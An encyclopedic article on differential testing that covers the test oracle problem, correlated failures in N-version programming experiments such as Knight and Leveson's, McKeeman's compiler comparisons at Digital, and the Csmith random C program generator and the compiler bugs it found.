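# Differential testing of compilers, SMT solvers and TLS certificate validation, and its use on AI-written code

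## Checking a program by comparing it with another

Differential testing finds errors in software by running the same input through two or more programs that should behave alike and investigating every difference between their answers. The tester doesn't have to work out the right answers beforehand, so the method is useful for programs whose output is hard to check. Researchers have applied it heavily to compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor; to SMT solvers, which decide whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true; and to the code that checks X.509 certificates, the signed documents that web servers use to prove their identity in TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. More recently, they have applied it to AI-written code. The standard account is William McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), which grew out of several years of compiler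 testing at the computer maker Digital.

### The test oracle problem

A short script can produce a million dates, formulas or C programs overnight as test inputs, but it is harder to know what the program should output for each one. Testers call whatever determines the right output a test oracle, which could be a table of expected results or a person with a calculator. McKeeman called the evaluation of results the "ugliest problem in testing", and random inputs make it harder. A test that a person designs usually has a purpose that implies the expected answer, but for a random test the tester can only follow the same tedious steps as the computer.

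Fuzzing tests a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. On its own, it can find crashes, because a crash is never the right result, but it can't detect when a program finishes normally and prints the wrong number.

The oracles engineers have are often less reliable than they look. Susan Brilliant and John Knight, computer scientists at the University of Virginia, gave two examples in an appendix to Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), a progress report to NASA. A flight simulator exposes control software that sends the aircraft visibly off course, but it misses a wrong output that is close enough to the right one for the aircraft to keep flying. An engineer who checks outputs by hand may make a mistake or use a faulty method, so the hand calculation is in effect a second, slower version of the program.

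In 1981, Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed testing a program against a second one, written independently from the same specification. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. Davis and Weyuker called the second program a "pseudo-oracle". Unlike a true oracle, which is right by definition, it has bugs of its own, so a disagreement needs explaining but doesn't show which program is wrong.

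In a simple example, three programs, A, B and C, report how many days February has in a given year of the Gregorian calendar. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400. The tester draws years at random. For 2023 all three programs print 28, and for 2024 all three print 29. For 1900, A prints 29 while B and C print 28. The tester checks the calendar rule only for 1900, where the programs disagree, and finds that A omits the exception for century years. McKeeman described this as a trade of computer cycles for human effort. The tester has little to check by hand because programs that mostly work seldom disagree.

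Real cases can be almost as small. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives a five-line C function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. The version of the GCC compiler shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled it into code that returns true. GCC without Ubuntu's patches did not have the bug.

### What a discrepancy can mean

If an input has exactly one right answer and two compilers produce programs that give different answers for it, at least one of the compilers is wrong. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs*, state roughly this principle but leave out the condition about the input. Their version is correct for the tests they describe. If the input has no single right answer, a discrepancy can mean any of four things.

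A disagreement may mean a bug in one program, as with the year 1900 above, or bugs in several. If B's author had also forgotten about centuries, the answers for 1900 would have been 29, 29 and 28, and a tester who trusted the majority would have filed a bug report against the only correct program. John Regehr, one of Yang's co-authors, met a similar case when the C compilers he was testing split three against three. Cuoq (2013), in *The problem with differential testing*, remarked that Frama-C, an analysis tool for C programs, predicts the correct value and would have made the vote four to three.

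A specification may not define the correct output for every input. Suppose two programs print the number of days in February of a given year. The Gregorian calendar began in 1582. For the year 1500, a program that applies the Gregorian rule to earlier years prints 28, and a program that uses the Julian calendar for those years prints 29. If the specification doesn't cover years that early, neither program has a bug and the input is a poor test. The C language has many such cases, which its standard calls undefined behaviour.

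A permitted difference occurs when the specification covers the input but allows more than one answer. The C standard requires compilers to report certain errors but does not specify the wording, so two correct compilers will print different text. McKeeman was not interested in rounding differences in the last digits of a decimal result, so he had his test programs print only a few significant digits.

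Cuoq (2012), in *Csmith testing*, describes a case where permitted differences nearly rule out differential testing. A static analyser predicts, without running a program, what values its variables may take. If a variable ends up as 5, one analyser may report a range of 0 to 10 and another a range of 0 to 12, and both are right. The comparison proves an error only if the two ranges have no value in common, so a real bug can easily go unnoticed. Cuoq and his colleagues gave up on comparing analysers with each other. In one set-up, they made Frama-C predict a single exact value and compared it with what the compiled program printed.

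Every false alarm takes up some of the time the method should save people. A tester therefore has to avoid inputs whose correct output is unsettled and ignore harmless differences when comparing outputs, or sort through the results afterwards.

### When programs agree on a wrong answer

If all three programmers had forgotten the leap-year rule for centuries, their programs would all have printed 29 for 1900, and the tester would have missed the error. Differential testing can't detect a mistake that every program makes in the same way, and refining the comparison doesn't change this.

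Cuoq saw two widely used compilers fail in the same way. He had written a small program to search for multiplications in which rounding the result twice, first to an extended format and then to ordinary double precision, gives a different number from rounding it once. Such cases are not rare, so he expected a long list, but the program printed none when compiled with GCC. He assumed the mistake was his, then tried Clang and got the same empty output. The machine code showed that both compilers had turned the comparison of the two products into a comparison of one register with itself. A differential tester would have reported no problem, because the two outputs matched. Cuoq noticed the failure only because he knew roughly what output to expect, so he was acting as the oracle. He added that both compilers seemed to use the same back end, LLVM, so a single bug may have caused both failures.

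Comparing two programs misses a bug when both give the same wrong answer. Let p be the share of inputs on which program A fails, and c the share of those failures in which program B gives the same wrong answer. A random test then exposes A's bug with probability p(1 − c), and the chance that at least one of n such tests exposes it is 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ.

In the calendar example, with years drawn evenly, A's p is 3 in 400. If B's author also forgot about centuries, c is 1 and comparing the two programs never reveals the bug. If B's author remembered centuries but forgot the exception for years divisible by 400, B fails on years such as 2000 and 2400, where A is right, so c is 0. Comparing two faulty programs can therefore reveal the faults in both, provided they fail on different inputs.

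Bugs that survive into finished software are usually much rarer than 3 in 400. The figures below are for p = 1 in 100,000.

| c | Chance of exposing the bug in 200,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | about 300,000 |
| 0.5 | 63% | about 600,000 |
| 0.9 | 18% | about 3 million |
| 0.98 | 4% | about 15 million |
| 1 | 0% | no number is enough |

Brilliant and Knight analysed this situation in 1987, calling c the "overlap ratio", and the formula above is their worst case. It assumes that B's matching bug is never discovered on its own. If someone does find and repair it, B no longer masks A's failures, and the chance of exposing A's bug rises from p(1 − c) to p per test. Suppose that c is 0.9 and that B fails alone as often as A's bug is exposed directly. The first discrepancy then appears after 5/p tests on average. Half the time it exposes A's bug. Otherwise,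 B is repaired and finding A's bug takes another 1/p tests on average. The overall average is 5.5/p tests, compared with 1/p with a perfect oracle and 10/p in the worst case.

Brilliant and Knight concluded that comparison is almost as powerful as a perfect oracle unless c is very close to 1. The mathematics supports this, and testers can often use ten times as much machine time. But a tester cannot determine c from the results, because comparison does not detect the failures that would reveal it. If two programs failed independently, c could be no larger than B's own failure rate, perhaps 1 in 100,000, and would hardly matter. A large c indicates correlated failures, meaning that the programs fail on the same inputs more often than chance would produce. Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found many such failures among 27 separately written programs.

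The choice of the second program therefore matters a lot. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe how engineers at Google run the same input through two versions of one program. This is a sensible way to catch bugs introduced by the latest change, but an older bug that the change didn't affect is in both versions, so c is 1 for that bug.

### Yes/no answers and checksums

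Two programs can fail on the same input for unrelated reasons. The tester sees a discrepancy only if their wrong answers differ, and a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. If a certificate should be rejected, every program that gets the verdict wrong accepts it, whatever the bug. The same is true of an SMT solver that answers "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". Brilliant and Knight sorted the inputs that make at least one of two programs fail into four classes: only A fails, only B fails, both fail with different outputs, and both fail with the same output. For yes/no questions, whenever both programs fail, the input belongs to the last class, which comparison cannot detect.

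In compiler testing, two wrong answers are less likely to match by chance. Each test program used by Yang and colleagues ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its global variables. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so two unrelated errors will almost never produce the same one. Suppose B fails on half of the inputs on which A fails, each time for an unrelated reason. With yes/no answers c is 0.5, and with checksums it is practically zero. Checksums protect only against chance matches, because two compilers that make the same mistake in the same place will print the same wrong checksum, however many bits it has.

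A tester with only one program can compare it with itself by using a metamorphic test, which runs the program on two related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as expected. Paul Ammann and Knight, in another appendix to the 1987 report, used a similar idea to make running programs tolerate faults. For example, if only the relative positions of a set of radar points matter, shifting them all by the same amount should leave the answer unchanged. Metamorphic tests don't need a second author, who might make the same mistakes as the first, but they can also miss errors. February has the same length in any two years 400 apart, and the calendar program that ignores centuries passes that test for every year because 400 is a multiple of 4.

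### Voting and bug finding

N-version programming also runs several programs side by side, but uses them to get correct answers in a finished system. Several teams write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and acts on the majority answer. This requires far more of the programs than differential testing does. The system must act immediately, before anyone can check the specification, so most of the versions must be right on each input. Differential testing can reveal a bug with a single input on which the programs disagree.

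Suppose that for the year 1900, A and B print 29 and C prints 28. A voting system outputs 29, which is wrong, while a tester sees the discrepancy, looks up the rule and finds the bugs in both A and B. Suppose again that B repeats A's wrong answer in 90% of A's failures, and that C is always right. The voting system then fails on at least 90% as many inputs as A would alone. In testing, C exposes A's bug whenever the bug causes a failure.

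Brilliant and Knight pointed out a further difficulty with using the same set of versions for both comparison testing and voting. Comparison before release removes faults that make the versions disagree, but it cannot remove faults that all versions share, which a vote cannot correct either. Figures on how often versions disagree before such testing are therefore a poor guide to how well voting will work afterwards.

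Majority votes are still modestly useful for finding bugs. With three or more compilers, Yang and colleagues treat the minority answer as the likely bug, so they know where to look first. McKeeman suggested also ranking competing compilers by the number of tests per million on which they disagree with the majority. Developers whose compiler was outvoted could then fix it or prove the majority wrong.

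## N-version experiments and the first compiler comparisons, 1978 to 1998

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), described N-version programming in a 1978 conference paper. The idea came from hardware, where engineers install three copies of a component and use the majority output, so the machine keeps working when one copy wears out. Copying a program doesn't give this protection because every copy has the same bugs, so Chen and Avizienis wanted separately written versions.

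The promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. If each of three versions fails independently on 1 input in 1,000, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a million. Engineers were already relying on multiple versions by the mid-1980s, as Knight and Leveson describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control its signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

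Several authors also recommended writing two versions to test them against each other, as Davis and Weyuker had proposed. In two earlier experiments, the researchers had accepted any output on which both versions agreed, so they could have missed errors the two versions shared.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system called the Launch Interceptor. The program receives up to 100 points that represent radar echoes. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results to decide whether to launch. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, including the intermediate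 results.

Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after another group's experiment revealed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions by email. All the programs used the same supplied function to compare decimal numbers, so harmless rounding differences would not count as failures.

The students received fifteen sample inputs with the right answers and tested their programs as they saw fit. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases were different for each program, because a common set would have filtered out the mistakes that several programs shared.

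Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They used a twenty-eighth program as the oracle, which had been through several million tests in the earlier experiment. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the oracle's. This method would have missed an error common to all 28 programs, but detecting one would only have added to the count of coincident failures. They estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of operation, since unusual inputs are rare for a real radar.

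Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. The average was about 700 failures per program, and the worst program failed 9,656 times. But different programs often failed on the same inputs.

| Programs failing on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,255 |

Knight and Leveson used each program's observed failure rate to calculate the probability that two or more programs would fail on the same input if they failed independently. This is 1 minus the probability that none fails, minus the probability that exactly one does. With their failure counts, the formula gives about 127 such tests in a million, a tenth of the observed number. The difference is much greater for failures of three or more programs, which would be expected on less than one test under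 independence but occurred on 704.

Their test statistic was z = (K − nP)/√(nP(1 − P)), where n is the number of tests and K the number with two or more failures. It measures how many standard deviations K lies above its expected value. A z above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and Knight and Leveson obtained 100.51.

Programs written at different universities also failed on the same tests, so shared teaching at one university doesn't explain the result. One Virginia program failed on 71 tests, and two Irvine programs failed on all 71 of them. Another Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of those. If the wrong outputs matched, a tester comparing these pairs would have seen none of the Virginia programs' failures. Comparing the first Virginia program with any of twelve other Irvine programs, out of eighteen, would have exposed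 all 71 of its failures, because those twelve were right on every one of those tests.

### The faults behind the coincidences

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some faults found in only one program were simple mistakes. One programmer, for example, gave a function y[i] instead of y[j]. The program still passed its acceptance test and failed on only 1,297 of the million inputs.

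The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the cosine hardly changes for angles near zero. Angles of 0 and 0.001 radians have cosines of 1 and 0.9999995, which a comparison to six digits treats as equal. Although all four programs had this fault, and it caused between 71 and 206 failures in each, it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

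The opposite happened with a mistake about straight lines. Three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one program but only 37 in another, because the two programs used the result differently. All 37 occurred on inputs where the first program also failed. Comparing the two programs could have missed all 37 failures in the second, but it would still have shown differences on the other 194 inputs, and anyone who traced those would have found the missing case.

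Programs also failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. This puzzled Knight and Leveson until they looked at everything each program computed for a given input, not just the faulty statement. For instance, three points almost in a line could make one program fail through rounding and another through a forgotten case. Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson published the full analysis in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990).

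### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment repeatedly in the late 1980s. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis thought that the students had not really practised N-version programming. He wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the procedure of Chen's experiment and Avizienis's published definitions. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an experiment by Kelly, although they conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. All of these studies used students. The student with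 the most real-time programming experience in Knight and Leveson's experiment had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but still shared several faults with others.

Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for software that lives depend on. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would be inadequate for such software, but the students had already tested their programs, and the acceptance test served only to confirm that the programs were fit for the experiment. Knight and Leveson doubted that more testing would have removed the correlation. In a study of eight other programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures. The people who write the tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

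Avizienis and Lyu also cited their own UCLA experiment, in which six teams wrote versions of flight-control software in six languages. The researchers found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, and that nobody had tested those six versions for independence. They also considered the versions too alike to be a fair test of diversity, because the 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and even intermediate values, whereas their own specification had left the design to the programmers.

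Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Joseph argued that the system produces a wrong result only if the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a flight system with no majority to act on has failed too. The distinction matters more for differential testing, where two different wrong outputs are a discrepancy and therefore a success. Knight and Leveson also reported that the results were the same when the programs voted separately on each of the 241 true-or-false values, for which wrong answers always match. This suggests that the distinction made little difference in their experiment.

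The best support for Knight and Leveson came from a repetition by a NASA group that included Kelly. The group had researchers at four universities produce 20 programs from a different specification and ran them on 921,000 inputs. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reached the same conclusion for programs written by AI systems.

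Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics supposed. They had studied one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and said that the result might not extend to others. Voting also reduced failures in their data. Groups of three versions failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, about one-eighteenth as often as single versions. If the versions had failed independently, their failure counts would have given a rate of about 1 in a million. Systems designed on that assumption would therefore have failed about forty times as often as their designers calculated.

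Aviation demands no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at this level of reliability, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

### Hard inputs and easy inputs

Programs can fail on the same inputs even if the programmers never meet and don't share an education. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this can happen simply because some inputs are harder than others.

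Of all the programmers who might write a given program, a share θ(x) would write a version that fails on input x. If two of these programmers are chosen independently at random, the probability that both their versions fail on x is θ(x)². For a randomly chosen input, the probability that a given version fails is the average of θ, and the probability that both fail is the average of θ². The failures would be independent only if the average of θ² equaled the square of the average of θ. The difference between the two is the variance of θ, which is never negative and is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input.

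Suppose that every programmer handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and that 10% of programmers fail on each of the remaining, hard inputs. An average program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in a million. But both fail on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100, and 1 input in 100 is hard, so they fail together on 1 input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

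This harms voting much more than it harms comparison. If program A fails, the input must be hard, so program B fails on it with probability 0.1. Even if the two wrong answers always match, the overlap c from the previous section averages 0.1, so a tester who compares the programs still sees 90% of A's failures. But a designer of a voting system who assumed independence would predict 100 times too few joint failures.

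Eckhardt and Lee worked out similar examples for larger systems. In one, single versions failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and 10% of programmers failed on the hardest inputs. A majority vote needed 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with 5 under the independence model. Adding versions makes the vote worse on any input that more than half of all programmers get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee assumed these distributions because they had no data from which to estimate real ones.

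Their result also concerns an average over many choices of programmers. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, in which case their failures overlap less than they would by chance. Still, the Launch Interceptor students gave the model some support. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

### McKeeman's compiler tests at Digital

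Most projects would have to pay for a second version of their program, but compiler developers can use compilers that other people have already written for the same language. Andy Payne began comparing C compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation, drawing on his experience of testing the company's Alpha processors. McKeeman and August Reinig continued the work in the company's compiler group.

The main difficulty in the first compiler comparisons was producing useful input. A compiler processes a program in stages, and an input that fails at one stage never reaches the next. The lexer divides the text into words and symbols, the parser works out how they fit together, and semantic analysis checks declarations and types. The compiler then generates and optimises machine code. McKeeman distinguished seven levels of input.

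| Level | Generated input | Part of the compiler reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | The lexer and its error messages, rarely anything further |
| 2 | Valid C words, separators and spaces | More of the lexer, and the parser's error handling |
| 3 | Programs with correct syntax | More of the parser, and error messages about declarations |
| 4 | Programs with correct types and declarations | Much of the semantic analysis; some programs compile and run |
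| 5 | Programs that obey every rule the compiler can check in advance | Code generation, since most programs compile and run |
| 6 | Programs that also break no rule while running | Code generation, with results on which compilers should agree |
| 7 | Programs built around a realistic model | Code generation, with printed output that makes differences visible |

Even tests at the low levels exposed bugs. One compiler crashed on random characters because a line was too long for its buffer. At level 2, another rejected numbers such as 0x000001 if they had too many leading zeros, and at level 3, one rejected the legal expression 1==1==1. McKeeman also added or deleted single characters and words in finished tests, because damaged programs were more likely to crash a compiler.

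For level 2 and above, the generator used a stochastic grammar, a set of rules for building C text with a probability attached to each rule. A rule can refer to itself, so with some probabilities the generator may never finish. Suppose an expression is two expressions joined by a plus sign with probability q, and a single number otherwise. The average count of numbers, L, then satisfies L = (1 − q) + 2qL, so L = (1 − q)/(1 − 2q). For q = 0.4, the average expression contains three numbers. For q = 0.6, the formula gives −2, which is impossible, and one expression in three would never end. McKeeman solved equations like this for the whole grammar and required every expected length to be finite and nonnegative.

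At level 5, many programs stopped with a runtime error, usually a division by zero. Comparisons in C yield 0 or 1, so random expressions are often zero. McKeeman made division rarer, but a generator can't exclude every illegal operation without also excluding some valid programs. He therefore reached level 6 by checking only the tests on which two compilers disagreed. For each one, the system generated the program again with every arithmetic operator replaced by a call to a function that checked the operands. For a << b, which shifts the bits of a left by b places, the function checked that b was not negative and was smaller than the number of bits in the word. If any check failed, the program had undefined behaviour and the system discarded the test.

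Before level 7, the random programs still printed too little to reveal errors and looked nothing like code that people write. At level 7, McKeeman started the generator from a partly written program that ended by printing its variables. A developer could also turn a customer's bug report into such a partial program and generate many similar programs to look for related bugs.

### What the tests found

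The system exposed new bugs in C compilers every day that Digital used it, although McKeeman gives no total. Most were in the compilers Digital used for comparison, but a significant number were in its own. One compiler treated the constant condition in "if (1.1)" as false. Another took twenty minutes to compile a single shift. Ten nested pairs of parentheses produced a false error message, a hundred crashed the compiler, and ten thousand brought down the server. The testers also generated compiler options, and the first such test revealed a compiler that couldn't compile its own header files.

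A typical failing program had 500 to 600 lines, too many for a developer to study. McKeeman's system shortened it by test-case reduction. It tried 23 kinds of change, such as removing a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and kept each change only if the failure remained. It repeated this until it could reduce the program no further, which often took 10,000 compilations or more. The final program was typically a few lines long.

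Random tests find the same bug repeatedly until someone fixes it. McKeeman had no automatic way to filter out the repeats, so whoever ran the system discarded duplicates and uninteresting cases from the reduced tests by hand and passed the rest to the developers. He also recommended fixing these bugs quickly so that they would stop recurring. The system automatically discarded any test that made a comparison compiler crash or loop, because it was not meant to report bugs in other people's compilers.

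The developers were often unimpressed, saying that nobody would write such code and that they had enough real errors to fix. McKeeman thought they had a point, and quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had told the group on a visit, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman concluded that differential testing suits software that already has few known bugs, and only if its developers want the results.

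McKeeman did not measure how often his compilers failed together, and he could not have done so just by comparing them. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to worry about such shared failures. Compiler writers work from the same language standard and presumably find the same passages difficult, so Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts some correlation. Many of McKeeman's compilers mishandled digraphs and trigraphs, C's rarely used substitute spellings for certain symbols, which also suggests correlation. A moderate overlap would matter little to a tester, as the example with hard and easy inputs shows, but nobody had measured the overlap for compilers. Yang and colleagues later reported no correlated failures among the C compilers they compared. It is unclear why these much larger programs should do better than those of Knight and Leveson's 27 students, which failed together on a few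 hundred lines of geometry.

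## Csmith and the random testing of C compilers, 2008 to 2011

McKeeman looked for undefined behaviour only after two compilers had disagreed, and his checks covered a small part of what the C standard leaves undefined. Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah built Csmith, a generator whose programs avoid undefined behaviour from the start, and spent three years testing compilers with it.

Csmith descends from Randprog, a 1,600-line program generator by Bryan Turner. Eric Eide and John Regehr enlarged Randprog and used it in 2008 to test how compilers handle variables marked "volatile", which requires the compiler to keep every read and write. All 13 compilers they tested mishandled some of these accesses, as Yang (2014) recounts in *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers*. Some failures seemed to have causes unrelated to volatile variables, so the group began to look for miscompilations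 in general. By 2011 the generator had grown to 40,000 lines of C++, and most of its complexity came from keeping the generated programs meaningful.

### Why random C programs are hard to use

C99, the 1999 edition of the C standard, lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, including following a null pointer and adding 1 to INT_MAX, the largest signed integer. Once a program does any of these things, the standard places no requirements on its output, and compilers rely on this when they optimize code. Intel's compiler, GCC and LLVM all replaced (x+1)>x with the constant 1 for a signed integer x, which is correct for every x below INT_MAX. The same compilers evaluated INT_MAX+1 as the most negative integer. A program that uses both expressions gets contradictory results, but neither result is a compiler bug.

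Undefined behavior can also have serious consequences outside testing. In Google's Native Client, which runs untrusted code in a browser, a routine rewrite made the program evaluate 1<<32 with 32-bit integers. The compiler then removed a security check, which it was allowed to do because that shift is undefined in C.

C99 also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the standard permits several results and a compiler need not choose consistently. In f() + g(), for example, either function may run first. If f sets a variable y to 1 and g sets it to 2, y can end up with either value.

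Long random programs almost always contain undefined behavior unless the generator prevents it. If each line had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something undefined, a 2,000-line program would have only a 14% chance of being free of it. The GCC versions that Yang and colleagues tested miscompiled fewer than 1 in 2,000 valid programs, so real bugs would have been hard to find among the false alarms. Yang adds that developers reject reports based on programs with undefined behavior and lose faith in whoever sends them.

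Csmith generates programs with pointers and arrays, along with functions, structures, loops and jumps. Leaving out pointers and arrays would remove many of the dangers, but also much of the code that compilers optimise most heavily. In 2011 Csmith still omitted strings, floating-point numbers, recursion and dynamically allocated memory. Yang decided against generating programs freely and discarding the bad ones, because no static analysis detects every problem and each discarded program wastes the time spent generating it.

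### How Csmith builds a program

Csmith begins with some random structure types and a function called func_1, to which it adds one fragment at a time:

1. It draws a construct from a table of probabilities. Where the program needs an expression, for example, the weights that Yang gives are 70 for a function call, 20 for a variable and 10 for a constant.
2. A filter checks whether the construct is allowed at this point. It rejects a "continue" statement outside a loop, for instance, and Csmith draws again until the filter accepts.
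3. If the construct refers to a variable or function, Csmith picks an existing one or creates a new one. It finishes a new function before returning to the one that calls it.
4. If the construct has parts, such as the condition and branches of an "if" statement, Csmith generates each part in the same way.
5. It updates its record of where each pointer may point.
6. It runs a set of safety checks. If they succeed, the fragment becomes part of the program. Otherwise, Csmith deletes the fragment and restores its records to their earlier state.

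The developers tuned about 80 probabilities by hand until the programs had what they considered a good mix of features. They also favoured existing variables over new ones, because compilers can delete calculations whose results are never used.

Csmith records the set of places each pointer might point to, with special entries for the null pointer and for a local variable that no longer exists. It lets the program follow a pointer only if neither entry is in the pointer's set. A separate analysis records which variables each expression may read or write. Csmith doesn't let a variable be written twice, or both written and read, between two points at which C guarantees that all earlier changes are complete, such as the ends of successive statements. The exception is an assignment that reads a variable's old value to compute its new one. If Csmith has generated p + func() and func might change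 p, it throws away the call and tries another operand. A constant is always safe, so Csmith can always find an operand.

Arithmetic needs a different treatment because Csmith doesn't know what values the variables will have. It replaces each risky operator with a call to a small wrapper function that checks the operands while the program runs. The following fragment is in the style of Csmith's output:

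```c
static int32_t g_2 = 7;
static int32_t g_3 = -1;

static int32_t safe_div(int32_t a, int32_t b)
{
    if (b == 0 || (a == INT32_MIN && b == -1))
        return a;
    return a / b;
}

static int32_t func_1(void)
{
    int32_t *l_4 = &g_3;
    for (g_2 = 0; g_2 < 3; g_2++)
        *l_4 = safe_div(g_2, *l_4);
    return g_2;
}
```

The first pass through the loop divides 0 by −1 and stores 0 in g_3. Without the wrapper, the next pass would divide 1 by zero. The wrapper returns its first operand instead, so g_3 becomes 1, and the last pass makes it 2. No one would normally define division this way, but it works for testing because every correct compiler must produce the same result. The wrapper also handles the most negative integer divided by −1, whose true result is too large to represent. Such checks are easy to get wrong, and Yang and colleagues found that several existing libraries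 for safe arithmetic performed undefined operations while checking for them.

Loops are also difficult because code that is safe on the first pass may be unsafe on the next. Suppose a loop stores 3 through a pointer p, and Csmith later adds a statement at the end of the loop that sets p to null. The store would then write through a null pointer on the second pass. Repeating the full analysis after every new statement would prevent this, but it would be slow. Csmith instead checks each new statement for a single pass, then analyses the whole loop when it is complete and deletes statements from the end until the program is safe. This made generation about three times faster.

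After generating func_1, Csmith adds a main function that calls it and prints a checksum of the global variables. The checksum leaves out pointers because correct compilers may put variables at different addresses. A checksum at the end can miss a wrong value that the program later overwrites. Yang considered also printing checksums along the way, but the extra code might have changed what the compilers did and hidden other bugs.

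Csmith also had bugs, and mistakes in its pointer analysis led to false reports. Csmith's developers therefore made it insert checks into the generated programs, for example that each pointer pointed to one of the variables the analysis had recorded for it. The C analysis tool Frama-C later exposed more errors, including uses of pointers to variables that no longer existed. Compiler developers rejected only four of the group's reports because the test program was invalid, and none after 2010.

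### Integer widths and endless programs

C99 also leaves 114 details to each implementation, which must document its choices. Csmith was not designed to avoid all of these, because Yang and colleagues believed that no realistically varied C program could. The most important is the width of int, the basic integer type. Csmith declares variables with fixed widths, but C converts small operands to int before calculating with them. Let x be an unsigned 16-bit variable holding 65,535. On a machine with 32-bit ints, x+1 is 65,536 and (x+1)>x is true. On a machine with 16-bit ints, x+1 wraps around to 0 and the comparison is false.

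A program can correctly give different answers on machines with different integer widths, so a tester using Csmith can compare only compilers whose targets have the same widths. Most targets fall into three groups. Ordinary 64-bit PCs have 32-bit ints and 64-bit longs, older PCs and many ARM processors use 32 bits for both, and some small embedded processors have 16-bit ints and 32-bit longs.

About one in ten of the generated programs seemed to run forever, so the testers stopped them after a time limit. Making every program finish would have required more rigid loops, and the testers would have missed compilers that wrongly end an endless program. One Csmith test contained an endless loop with no other effect. LLVM's optimiser correctly treated the code after the loop as unreachable, but then deleted the loop because it did nothing, so the compiled program crashed instead of running forever.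 Yang counted eight parties who had independently reported this bug, starting in 2006.

### The bugs

In the main campaign, Yang and colleagues tested whatever compilers they could, without a fixed plan, and reported bugs to 11 development teams. Five of the compilers were open source, five were commercial, and the other was CompCert, whose design is partly proved. Csmith made every compiler crash and also produce wrong code from valid programs. The published total was more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks the next release. The count had reached 344 when Yang and colleagues finished preparing the paper, and 461 by July 2012. They estimated the cost at less than $1,000 per bug, including salaries and machines.

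In at least eight cases, a compiler developer marked someone else's report of a wrong-code bug as a duplicate of one from the Utah group. This was evidence against the complaint by McKeeman's colleagues that nobody would write the code in his tests. Another case emerged after the paper appeared. In March 2011, the group had reported that GCC could overwrite a neighbouring variable when storing to a bit-field, a part of a structure that occupies only a few bits. The bug was still unfixed in February 2012, when Linux programmers found that it had miscompiled the Btrfs file system, where it overwrote a lock that kept simultaneous operations from interfering with each other. GCC's developers fixed it the following month.

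Of the 66 classified GCC bugs, 49 were in the middle end, the part of a compiler that optimises a program after the front end has read it and before the back end produces machine instructions. LLVM was younger, and its bugs were more spread out, with 10 in the front end, 75 in the middle end and 74 in the back end. Csmith's design contributed to this pattern. For example, its developers left out extra parentheses and alternative spellings of the same loop because compilers remove such differences early on.

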